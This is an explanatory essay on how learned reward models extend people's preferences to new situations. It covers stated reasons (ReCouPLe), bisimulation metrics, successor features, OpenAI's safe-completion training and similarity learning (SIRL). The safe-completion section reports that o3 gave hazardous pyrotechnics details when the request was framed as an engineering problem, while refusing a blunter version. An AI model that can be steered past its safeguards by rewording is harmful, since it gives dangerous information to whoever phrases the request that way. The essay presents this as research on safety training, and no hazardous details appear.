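Suppose φ has two numbers, and early in training the first reflects size and the second redness. Let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1). Picking up the large red box gives φ = (1, 3), and picking up the small blue box gives φ = (0, 0). The scores are 4 and 0, so the model makes the right choice, but 3 of the 4 points come from redness. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box is (1, 0) and scores 1, while the small red box is (0, 3) and scores 3, so the robot picks up the wrong box.

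Training reduces the sum of three penalties, or loss terms. The *reason loss* applies the Bradley–Terry formula to r∥ alone. In the example, the gap in r∥ is 1, which gives the person's choice a probability of only 73%, so this term pushes the gap wider.

The second term limits how much the rest of the score, r⊥, can contribute, and it comes in two versions. The equality variant penalises the squared difference between the two values of r⊥, which is 3² = 9 here, and so pushes r⊥ to be the same for both movements. The inequality variant requires only that the gap in r∥ be larger than the gap in r⊥. It puts the two gaps into the same exponential formula, which gives exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(3)], or about 12%, so training pushes in the same direction but tolerates some difference in r⊥. This variant also keeps the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the whole score.

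The third term applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the total score. It stops the network from encoding everything about a movement along the direction of the reason.

Suppose training ends with (4, 1) for the large red box and (0, 1) for the small blue one. The scores are 5 and 1, and the second number is now the same for both boxes. If the representation no longer encodes redness, swapping the colours changes nothing and the robot picks up the large box. Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few recurring reasons explain most choices and the movements differ in little else. The inequality variant suits data with many different reasons.

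### Swapping the colours

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training data, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. The test swapped the colours.

Working from camera images, an ordinary reward model trained only on picking predicted 83.3% of comparisons correctly with the original colours and 16.7% with the colours swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%. The two figures add up to 100%, as we would expect if the model went by colour and ignored size. The table gives the picking results for models that learned from two or four tasks at once.

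| Method | Original colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, two tasks | Swapped colours, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 87.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 84.7% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality variant | 94.0% | 43.3% | 96.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality variant | 98.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

The second row adapts the approach of Peng and colleagues to free text. It rewards the model for predicting the choice from the reason's direction, but doesn't stop it from using colour too. The gap between this row and the last suggests that naming the right feature is less than half of what is needed, and that the model also has to stop using the others. A test on a version of the task where the models received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers supports this. When the researchers removed the second loss term, average accuracy on swapped colours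 in the two-task setting fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, barely above the comparisons-only model's 71.0%.

The gains were less consistent in that version. On picking, the equality variant scored 82.0% with two tasks but only 77.3% with four. On pulling, it scored 86.0%, while the comparisons-only model trained on the same four tasks scored 90.7%.

The stated reason alone can't account for the improvement. If the network trained only on the picking task, it could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every loss term, because the red cube is always the larger one. The training data rule this out only because they include another task with the same reason and the opposite colours, where representing redness along that direction would give wrong answers. A model trained only on comparisons sees the same tasks, but it can learn to prefer red for picking and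 blue for pushing. A reason shared across tasks makes that shortcut harder to learn, and Hwang and colleagues explain their result in similar terms.

So a stated reason helps by linking cases in which the spurious feature differs. If every large box in a home is red, the sentence about size would probably help much less. A stated reason might not have prevented the feeding robot's mistake either. "Because it brings the spoon closer to the mouth" is a true reason, but as long as every approach comes from the front, signed distance fits it as well as real distance does.

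### Backgrounds, new tasks and missing reasons

The cube experiments used one reason throughout. In a second set, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, with or without a wall in the way, and the reasons varied (for example, "maintains firm grip on puck"). Without the wall, the preferred movements all had a blue background and the others a grey one. With the wall, the researchers reversed the colours. When they swapped the backgrounds at test time, ordinary models trained on a single task scored 23.3% without the wall and 11.3% with it. The equality variant scored 71.3% and 76.0%, and the inequality variant 79.3% and 90.0%. The inequality variant is more tolerant, so it was expected to do better when different comparisons have different reasons.

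Learning the reasons behind ratings can also help a model predict preferences on a task that nobody has rated. Hwang and colleagues trained models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal, then tested them on lifting a puck to a goal with no wall. The comparisons-only model predicted 54.7% of the new comparisons, barely better than guessing, while the equality variant predicted 66.3% and the inequality variant 62.7%. The test contained only 100 comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and a model that is wrong a third of the time is still a poor guide. But robots trained on the variants' rewards also did better on the new task. Across the puck tasks, accuracy on shifted comparisons had a correlation of 0.92 with the robots' success, which made it much more informative than held-out accuracy, which was misleading in the study by Tien and colleagues.

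People would not have to explain every choice. With the cubes described by numbers, the equality variant reached 82.0% accuracy on swapped picking when every comparison came with a reason, and still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of them did. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", raised accuracy to 86.7%.

A program generated all these reasons and ratings, and the robots were simulated. For the puck tasks, the program worked out how many points each component of the true reward added to the preferred movement's lead, then picked one component at random as the reason, favouring larger contributions. If grip added 2 points and progress towards the goal added 1, it would cite grip 73% of the time and progress 27%. This imitates a person who usually mentions the main factor and sometimes a lesser one. It also means every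 reason named a component of the true reward, which human explanations might not do.

### Showing cases where the features come apart

A designer can also separate size from colour without asking for reasons, by showing someone a large blue box next to a small red one and asking which they prefer. One such comparison provides the information that the person's stated reason was meant to give.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) choose comparisons from existing recordings with this aim. In some of their simulated grid worlds, an agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to value calm water. Their program picks the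 recording whose place in a ranking would most reduce the program's uncertainty, and a person then places it in the ranking. In a world with lava, their method's average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. Each method had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong.

This can work only if some recordings separate the two features. If every recording pairs large with red, someone has to stage a new situation. *CRED* (2026) designs new environments for its comparisons and tests the resulting rewards on physical robots in a tabletop task and a navigation task. As with the mushrooms, the participants' instructions fixed the "true" preferences in advance.

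A separating case is easy to stage with boxes but much harder with a diary, because the user would have to suffer, or at least imagine, another breach of privacy. Stated reasons are most useful when such a case is expensive, dangerous or unpleasant to produce.

### Incomplete and mistaken reasons

People usually mention what stands out and leave out what seems obvious, but the swapping method takes an omission to mean that the feature doesn't matter. In the diary example, it generates a comparison in which the user prefers no dentist appointment and an unopened diary to an appointment booked by prying. The user may agree but never said so, and someone with a bad toothache may not. As a precaution, Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the comparison at hand and do not assume that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere. This limits the problem but does not rule out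 the doubtful dentist comparison, which uses only those values.

The equality variant of ReCouPLe makes the same assumption when it requires everything outside the stated reason to count equally for both movements. The inequality variant partly addresses this by letting other features contribute as long as the stated one dominates. Users also explain many choices, so they may mention a concern in one explanation that they left out of another. This helps with common concerns, but a rare and serious one could go unmentioned until the system acts against it.

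Mistaken reasons are worse than missing ones. Someone might complain about privacy when they were really hurt by being embarrassed in front of a particular guest. A method that relies on the complaint will suppress the true cause, whereas an ordinary model would have kept it as a possibility. The experiments with ReCouPLe varied how reasons were worded and how many were missing, but did not include systematically false ones. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy. A system could look for mistaken reasons by checking whether the stated reason predicts the same user's other choices. This check works only if the stated and real reasons predict different outcomes for some of those choices.

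A reason may also be true and complete but too general. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 people described when a robot's distance from a stove should matter. Seven gave much the same description, and the other five each had their own variation. Some disagreed about a stove that was switched off. One treated all positions as equally good, while another still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above it. Both could have said "because it stays away from the stove" about the same movement, but that reason would not have been enough to predict where they disagreed.

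Some preferences may have no separable reasons. Peng and colleagues mention a person who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounciness as such. If asked which feature was decisive, that person would name one, but would probably be making it up.

### The extrapolator's circle

Knowing the correct reason behind a rating doesn't tell us whether that reason applies in a new situation. To carry a finding from one case to another, we have to know that the same causes operate in both. But if we know that much about the second case, we may already know the answer there without needing the first. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem as the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, and Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, traces it back to LaFollette and Shanks in 1996.

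Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find the effect in mice. Grouping the animals by appearance or ancestry would put rats with mice and reveal nothing about the effect on humans, who cannot ethically be exposed to the poison in an experiment. Researchers instead compared how the three species metabolize it. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better model for humans on this question.

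Steel calls the method *comparative process tracing*. It avoids the circle by comparing the two cases only at stages where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every effect must pass through. If that stage works the same way in both cases, earlier differences can't affect the result.

The diary example has a plausible stage of this kind. The user's objection may depend on a single judgement about whether the writing in an object is private, whatever the object looks like. An assistant that knew whether the user considered the writing in the recipe notebook private could ignore the cover, the paper and the handwriting. It would still need that fact about the new case, but that is much less than knowing how the user would rate every action involving the notebook. The shortcut fails if the user could object for another reason, for example because the notebook belonged to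 their grandmother and the pages are fragile.

Khosrowi doubts that process tracing works as well for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused it. A prediction concerns an effect that has not happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and planners want to know whether they would do the same in another, where people might use them as fishing nets. Local statistics will contain no evidence of how people there use the nets until someone hands them out. Preference extrapolation is a prediction of this kind, because if an assistant has never opened the notebook, its user has never reacted to the notebook being open.

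Khosrowi also distinguishes three levels at which cases can differ: the degree to which a cause is present, the strength of its effect, and the structure through which it works. Extra teaching might raise marks in one school but lower them in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need it. ReCouPLe deals mainly with the first level. It estimates the degree to which a new movement has the stated feature and assumes that the feature counts in the same way as before. The two users who disagreed about the cold stove differed at a deeper level, which measuring distance would not reveal.

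As a partial remedy, Khosrowi suggests asking the people concerned. Villagers could say whether they would hang up a net or fish with it, though they may misjudge their own behaviour or have a motive to misreport it. He argues that such questions avoid the circle because the answers reveal parts of the process and not the final effect on malaria. Preferences are unusual in this respect, because a user can simply say whether the assistant may open the notebook. The answer makes extrapolation unnecessary for that case, so the circle becomes mainly a problem of cost. "May I open this?" covers one object, whereas "Is anything on this shelf private?" covers a whole shelf, and a good causal question is one whose answer applies to many unrated situations. (Asking users directly which situations are alike is a separate proposal, which a later section examines.)

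Even when tracing succeeds, Steel's central result establishes only that a cause operates in some part of the new population, as Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*. She objects that this does not identify the mechanism there, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Similarly, in the diary case, knowing that the user would mind an intrusion does not show whether they would mind it more than a missed appointment.

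Some philosophers also deny that extrapolation always needs this much causal knowledge. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that evidence of mechanisms is not essential, and Russo observes that researchers routinely apply the results of drug trials to larger populations without comparing mechanisms. The cube experiments partly fit this view. When the cubes had their original colours and were described by numbers, comparisons-only models already predicted 95% to 100% of choices, so adding reasons could barely improve the predictions.

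It is hard to know when a new situation is of this harmless kind. Steel considers a rule he calls *simple induction*, under which a finding carries over unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that the less we know about a new case, the fewer differences we can identify, so the rule permits extrapolation most freely when we know least.

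## Outcome-based similarity: going by what follows

On the outcome-based view, two situations are alike if the same actions lead to equally good results in both, even if they look different. A wine glass at the edge of a counter doesn't look much like a vase at the edge of a bookshelf, but a careless nudge would break either one. An acrylic copy of the wine glass looks identical to it but would survive the same nudge. A robot that judged similarity by outcomes could extend a complaint about a broken glass to the vase but not to the acrylic copy, without anyone explaining what was wrong with the nudge.

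This view has an exact form in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

### The bisimulation metric

Researchers in that field usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, and a reward for each action. Later rewards count for less, so with a discount of γ = 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 points and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted total of rewards from there under the best possible behaviour.

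Two states are *bisimilar*, regardless of how they look, if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a program can apply it by starting with all states in one group and splitting groups until every pair of states within a group meets the condition.

The definition is too strict for practical use, because a difference of one in a million in a single probability can make two states count as different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. Rescaled to the same units as value, it is

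D(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and W measures how much the probabilities of the next state differ after that action in each of the two states. W is the smallest total of p × D(u, v) over the shifts needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each shift moves a probability p from state u to state v.

Suppose a home robot finishes its work and parks for good, either in the hallway or in the bedroom. Its owner values a tidy home at 1 point per step but deducts 0.2 points for every step in which the robot's fan hums in the bedroom. The two end states therefore pay 1 and 0.8 per step forever. They differ by 0.2 now and, after discounting, by the same distance again from the next step on:

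D = 0.2 + 0.9 D, which gives D = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2

One step earlier, the robot stands outside one of the two rooms and earns nothing. These two states differ only in what comes next, so the distance between them is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. (On the 0-to-1 scale that Ferns and colleagues suggest, the distances 2 and 1.8 become 0.2 and 0.18.) W accounts for chance. If a robot with a worn wheel is equally likely to roll into either room, half of its probability must move a distance of 2 to match a robot that always reaches the hallway. The two starting states are then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 apart.

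These distances equal the differences in value, since the parked robots' values are 10 and 8 and the values one step earlier are 9 and 7.2. Ferns and colleagues prove that the distance is never smaller than the difference in value, but it can be larger. If the charger is behind the left door in one house and the right door in another, a robot can do equally well in both. But praise for going left in the first house shouldn't carry over to the second, and the metric separates the two houses because going left has different results in each.

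Small errors can add up, though. If a program treats all states within a distance of 0.1 of a chosen state as one state, then under the simplest guarantee their values can be wrong by up to 2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, which is as large as the whole difference between parking in the hallway and parking in the bedroom. The actual errors in a small demonstration were well below the theoretical limits, but those limits loosen as the program gives more weight to the future.

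### Ignoring the background

The exact calculation compares every pair of states under every action. Ferns and colleagues demonstrated it on a grid of 25 squares, but a robot with a camera sees far too many different images to compare every pair. Researchers therefore train neural networks to produce embeddings whose distances approximate the metric, or that at least place bisimilar situations together.

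Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, take the second approach with a method called VIBES. An encoder compresses the robot's full record of images and actions so far into a short list of numbers. The encoder is trained to make this list enough to predict the next reward and the next list. A second network predicts the next list from the full record. If its predictions are better than those made from the short list alone, the encoder has discarded something useful, and training pushes the encoder to keep it.

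This objective does not penalise the encoder for keeping irrelevant details. The pressure to drop them comes from a limit on how much the list can hold, and Freed and colleagues test whether this works by experiment instead of proving it. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a cube in front of a background chosen from 88 real indoor scenes. For each of six training runs, the researchers took 5,000 camera frames and found each frame's five nearest neighbours among frames from other attempts. With their encoder, only 8.0% of the neighbours shared the frame's background, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3, a well-known method that learns by reconstructing the image. For an encoder that ignored the background completely, the figure would be about 1.1%.

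The neighbours under VIBES came from different rooms but had the gripper and cube in similar positions. In another task, where an arm had to reach a goal, the encoder also grouped rotated copies of the same scene, because the same movements solve them. A general-purpose image embedding would probably not group scenes this way.

Ignoring the background did not make the robot better at lifting the cube. DreamerV3 scored slightly higher on average than VIBES, although the difference was not statistically significant and DreamerV3 used about three times as many learned parameters. But on a harder set of six tasks, with videos playing behind the robot, changing colours and a moving camera, VIBES averaged 701 points and DreamerV3 averaged 277.

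The distance itself may contribute little to such results. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced DBC, an influential method for learning the distance from images, and aimed to show that it resists distractors. But DBC scored only 68 on the same six tasks, the lowest of any method that Freed and colleagues compared. It also did worst of the five metric-learning methods that Luo, Ni and colleagues tested across 370 combinations of task and noise in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025). They found that greyscale videos, the usual distractor in earlier work, were not much harder to handle than a plain background, so earlier successes are weaker evidence than they seemed.

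Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric gives a distance of zero to two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The practical versions lose this guarantee, partly because they consider only the actions the robot currently tends to take. To find out what the metric contributes, they trained separate encoders on different objectives and checked how close together each one placed observations that differed only in noise. Encoders trained on the metric alone filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained just to predict its own next output. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from learning to predict what follows, which still supports the outcome-based view.

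### Needing the reward in advance

A more basic problem for preference learning is that the formula for D contains the reward, which the system is supposed to learn from the ratings. In the parking example, the distance between the hallway and the bedroom is ten times what the owner deducts per step for the noise. It is 2 if the owner deducts 0.2 points, 10 if the owner deducts a full point, and 0 if the owner isn't bothered by the noise. A system that doesn't know how much the owner minds can't tell whether the two situations are alike, which is another form of the extrapolator's circle.

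VIBES has the same limitation. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that it discards whatever doesn't affect one particular reward, so the encoder has to be retrained when the reward changes. For example, an encoder trained to ignore wallpaper for a cube-lifting robot would be of little use to a robot that hangs pictures.

One reply is to separate the forecast from its evaluation. The system first describes what it predicts will follow, such as how long the home will stay tidy and how long the fan will hum. It then uses the ratings to learn what each of these is worth. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a technique of this kind, called *successor features*, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. For each action in each state, the program estimates the expected discounted total of every feature. It then multiplies each total by a learned weight and adds the results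 to get the action's value.

Parking in the hallway leads to 10 discounted steps of tidiness and none of noise, while parking in the bedroom leads to 10 of each. These forecasts don't depend on what the owner thinks of noise. If the system learns weights of 1 for tidiness and −0.2 for noise from ratings of other situations, such as vacuuming at night, then the hallway has a value of 10 and the bedroom 8, a distance of 2. These totals also depend on what the robot does afterwards, so Knox and colleagues estimate them for a range of behaviours and give the most weight to whichever scores best under the current reward.

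Attaching ratings to outcomes might have prevented some of the failures described earlier. A reward model that scored forecasts of how much food reached the mouth would have given no extra reward for a spoon behind the patient's head. The "scratched" signal that helped the scratching robot was an outcome feature, but the researchers supplied it because they already knew that scratching was the goal.

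The reply therefore works only for features that someone has thought to include. Listing every feature a person might care about doesn't fully solve this, because a system that forecasts the wallpaper as a possible outcome no longer ignores it. A longer list is less likely to omit something important, but the system then needs more ratings to learn which features don't matter. Freed and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between VIBES and DreamerV4, which learns a general-purpose representation from unlabelled video but needs a much larger model and more data.

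### From judging requests to judging answers

OpenAI has applied a form of outcome-based similarity to chatbots, with a written policy specifying which outcomes count. It previously trained its models to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of that approach with two prompts to o3, a reasoning model trained this way. Both prompts asked for the same hazardous technical details about pyrotechnics, so a full answer to either would have given the reader the same dangerous information. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that asked more bluntly how to do it.

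The older training aimed to make the model respond to the user's intent, which affects what happens next. But a model can't observe intent directly and has to infer it from the wording, so it could treat two requests for the same thing as different because they are worded differently.

*Safe-completion* training grades the reply instead. Each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

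reward = h × s

A reply that clearly or severely violates OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of zero and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Borderline violations get intermediate safety scores. Helpfulness can be indirect, so a reply that declines the request but offers a good alternative can also score well.

In an invented example, three replies to a hazardous request are scored for helpfulness and safety. A full answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a reply that explains the risk and refers the user to licensed professionals gets 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the third reply. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero. If they were averaged instead, the full answer would earn 0.45, not far behind the refusal's 0.55.

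OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A user who asks about the strategies of car thieves can get a broad overview of commonly known methods but no working instructions. When GPT-5, which was trained in the new way, received the engineering-style prompt about pyrotechnics, it withheld the specifics, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

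Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two models that had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. The production comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (unclear intent) or malicious, and graded four replies to it.

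In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. In the production comparison, GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Safe replies also became more helpful. In the controlled comparison, the largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. But a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition, so some of the gain comes from how the researchers measured helpfulness.

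Human ratings are a partly independent check, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without knowing which model had written which reply.

| Human judgement | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe-completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
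| Reply is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The differences in safety are small, but clearly unsafe replies became a third less common in the controlled comparison and half as common in the production one. The main evidence for the new training is therefore that the models were more helpful without becoming less safe, and that their mistakes were less serious.

The researchers looked more closely at the severity of mistakes on 620 biology prompts, for which a detailed answer could be dangerous. Of the replies the grader marked unsafe, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, so the overall fall in replies with that level of risk was larger than these figures suggest. Some of the fall may reflect other differences between the models. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts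 stayed the same, helpfulness rose by about half a point, and unsafe replies became less severe.

The policy doesn't go by outcomes alone, however. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even high-level information that the policy would otherwise allow. Outcomes can partly justify this rule, because an overview is more likely to contribute to harm if the reader has just announced a plan. But widely known information would add little even then, so the rule probably also reflects a reluctance to help someone who has declared a harmful aim, regardless of how much difference the help would make.

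Another limitation is that the safety score measures only whether one reply complies with a policy, not the actual outcome. Several replies that each comply could still add up to a dangerous set of instructions. OpenAI's results show that the graded replies improved, but they don't show that less harm followed.

OpenAI has since extended this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has sections on safe completions for users under 18 and for models acting as agents, and both reappear in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (late October 2026). The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised biology model, lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards. This suggests that who the user is matters as well as what the reply contains.

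Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, try to get similar replies from small open-weight models without retraining them. Their program adjusts a model's internal activity as the model writes, first towards refusing and then towards explaining the problem and suggesting alternatives. It does this only when the model's internal response to the request already leans towards refusal, so the request still determines which replies change. They also tested an older detector that compares each request with typical harmful and harmless examples, much as nearest-neighbour prediction does. It missed many harmful prompts with adversarial wording.

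### Whether people care only about results

The outcome-based view assumes that people rate behaviour by its results. Most reward learning makes the narrower assumption that people comparing two short clips of behaviour prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption against one based on *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available.

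Suppose each step costs a delivery van 1 point until it reaches its destination, which is four steps away. One clip shows the van driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it driving two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so a model based on sums expects people to be indifferent. When nothing is left to chance, regret is the value of the starting position minus the rewards collected and the value of the final position:

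- towards the destination: −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0
- away from the destination: −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4

With a gap of 4, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% probability that a person prefers the van driving towards its destination.

The researchers recruited people online and taught them a game of this kind, in which a van gained 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They analysed 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum model and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model fitted the choices closely. Still, the rewards learned with regret led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from.

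This result doesn't show that people care about anything besides outcomes. Someone who dislikes a clip because the van ends far from its destination is still judging by outcomes, including those that come after the clip. Participants may also have compared the van's progress with what was possible from its starting position, which would mean judging how well it was driven. The main statistical test combined the values of the starting and final positions, so it can't separate these explanations. As in the mushroom study, participants had learned the scoring rules beforehand.

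The difference between judging results and judging decisions is clearer when luck is involved. Suppose a safe option scores nothing, while a gamble is equally likely to win 9 points or lose 10. The gamble loses half a point on average, so taking it is a mistake even when it wins. A lucky gambler does better than someone who plays safe if we judge by results, but worse if we judge by regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the interface's design can influence which they choose. Their game involved no chance, so it did not test this.

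The difference matters for extrapolation. If a robot carries six glasses at once and happens to drop none, its owner may be pleased that the glasses arrived intact. A system that interprets this as approval of the decision will carry six glasses again and may well break some. Asking the owner to rate the plan before they see the result would avoid that ambiguity.

Moral judgements provide clearer evidence that people care about means. Psychologists have put the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, to many thousands of people. Most approve of pulling a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. Most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, even though one person dies and five survive in both cases. A system that looked only at the number of deaths would predict the same rating for both.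 Pushing the man involves physical force and also uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, so a system can't learn from this comparison alone which of those differences should count in a new situation.

### How finely to describe an outcome

A defender of the outcome-based view can reply that counting deaths describes the outcome too coarsely. "Someone pushed a man to his death and five people survived" also describes an outcome, and it differs from what happens when someone pulls the switch.

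The bisimulation metric can account for this, because its reward depends on the action as well as the state. In the diary example, suppose that opening the diary and opening the recipe notebook both finish the task and lead to the same situation. The distance between the two cases is zero if only finishing the task earns points, but 1 if opening private writing without permission loses a point. Permission may depend on something the user said the day before, which a photograph of the room would not show, but a state can include the past. VIBES, for example, uses the robot's whole history.

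A detailed enough description of an outcome can therefore capture any preference about means. But this brings back Goodman's problem, because if each outcome includes everything about how it came about, no two are the same and no rating can carry over from one to another. The description has to leave out some details, ideally the ones that make no difference to the user. A system that could identify those details would already have most of what causal similarity requires.

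The two views can still disagree when the person giving the rating is wrong about the consequences. Suppose an owner approves of a robot watering a cactus every day because the owner believes this keeps the plant healthy. If the robot finds a second cactus, the same belief would lead the owner to approve of watering it every day too, so causal similarity extends the approval. But an accurate forecast shows that both plants will rot. Causal similarity better predicts what the owner would say now, while the forecast is a better guide to what the owner would want after learning the facts. To use the forecast this way, the robot must also be right that the owner wants to keep the cactus alive and doesn't simply enjoy the routine.

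## Asking people which situations are alike

So far, the designer has chosen whether to compare situations by appearance, causes or outcomes. But users often know better than the designer which situations should be treated the same way. Some researchers therefore argue that a system should learn its similarity measure from users instead of having a designer choose it. The system would first ask users which situations are alike, then learn what each of them prefers.

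Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make this case in *SIRL* with a home robot that carries a mug of coffee to the table. On some days the user wants the robot to keep the mug low, because it is a favourite and might break if dropped. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the robot should stay well above the table. It should usually keep coffee away from the laptop, but it can put a small espresso right beside the laptop to leave the rest of the table free. The user's wishes change, but they always concern two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. A robot that already represents those features should need only a few ratings to learn what the user wants that day.

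### Three movements at a time

People find it hard to say whether two movements are similar without first deciding how similar is enough. SIRL therefore has a person look at three movements and pick the two that are most alike.

Suppose movements A and B both keep the mug low and far from the laptop, but curve in opposite directions. Movement C follows almost the same path as A but passes over the laptop. A user who worries about spills picks A and B as the similar pair, although A and C look more alike.

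A neural network turns each movement into a list of numbers, and d is the squared distance between two lists. Each answer contributes a *triplet loss*, which training tries to reduce:

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

The loss is zero only if A is closer to B than to C by at least a margin α. Since the person treated neither A nor B as the reference, SIRL adds the same expression with A and B swapped.

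If α is 1 and the untrained network places A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 1), the squared distances are 4 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. The loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 with A as the reference and 4 − 5 + 1 = 0 with B. Training pulls A and B together and pushes C away. Once B is at (0.5, 0) and C is at (0, 2), both terms are zero and this answer no longer affects training.

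After people have given enough answers, the embedding stays fixed, and the robot learns a separate reward model for each person on top of it, using ordinary comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who wants the mug low and someone who wants it high can share an embedding. SIRL's loss is similar to the ones used to train many image encoders, but its "alike" pairs come from people, while developers of image encoders usually generate theirs automatically, for example by altering copies of the same picture.

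### Simulated users and real ones

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users in two environments. In one, a robot crossed a 5-by-5 grid containing two obstacles and a laptop, and the relevant features were its distance from each object and its final angle. In the other, a robot arm moved over a tabletop, and the relevant features were its height above the table, whether it stayed upright, and its distance from a laptop and from a person. Each arm movement was represented by 2,037 numbers, most of them irrelevant.

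The researchers compared SIRL with three other ways of getting an embedding. One compressed and reconstructed the movements without human input. Another learned from the preferences of 1, 10 or 50 simulated users. The third was an untrained network with random parameters. They measured how well a linear formula could recover the true features from each embedding, and how well reward models built on it predicted the choices of 20 new simulated users.

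With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With 100 answers, its reward models for the arm did no better than guessing unless the network had first been trained to reconstruct movements. Training on preferences often gave worse results than the random network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up spurious features, and that starting with these is worse than starting with no learned features.

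The simulations gave SIRL an advantage, though, because the simulated users answered each question by computing which two movements were closest in the true features. They never judged by appearance or overlooked a relevant feature. The results show that a network can recover a similarity measure from consistent answers, but not that people have such a measure.

For the user study, the researchers recruited ten people on campus, most with a technical background. Each answered 100 similarity questions about the arm, which now had only two relevant features, the table and the laptop. Each then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above, and made 100 comparisons based on it. The researchers trained one embedding on everyone's similarity answers and compared it with a random network, the best realistic alternative in the simulations.

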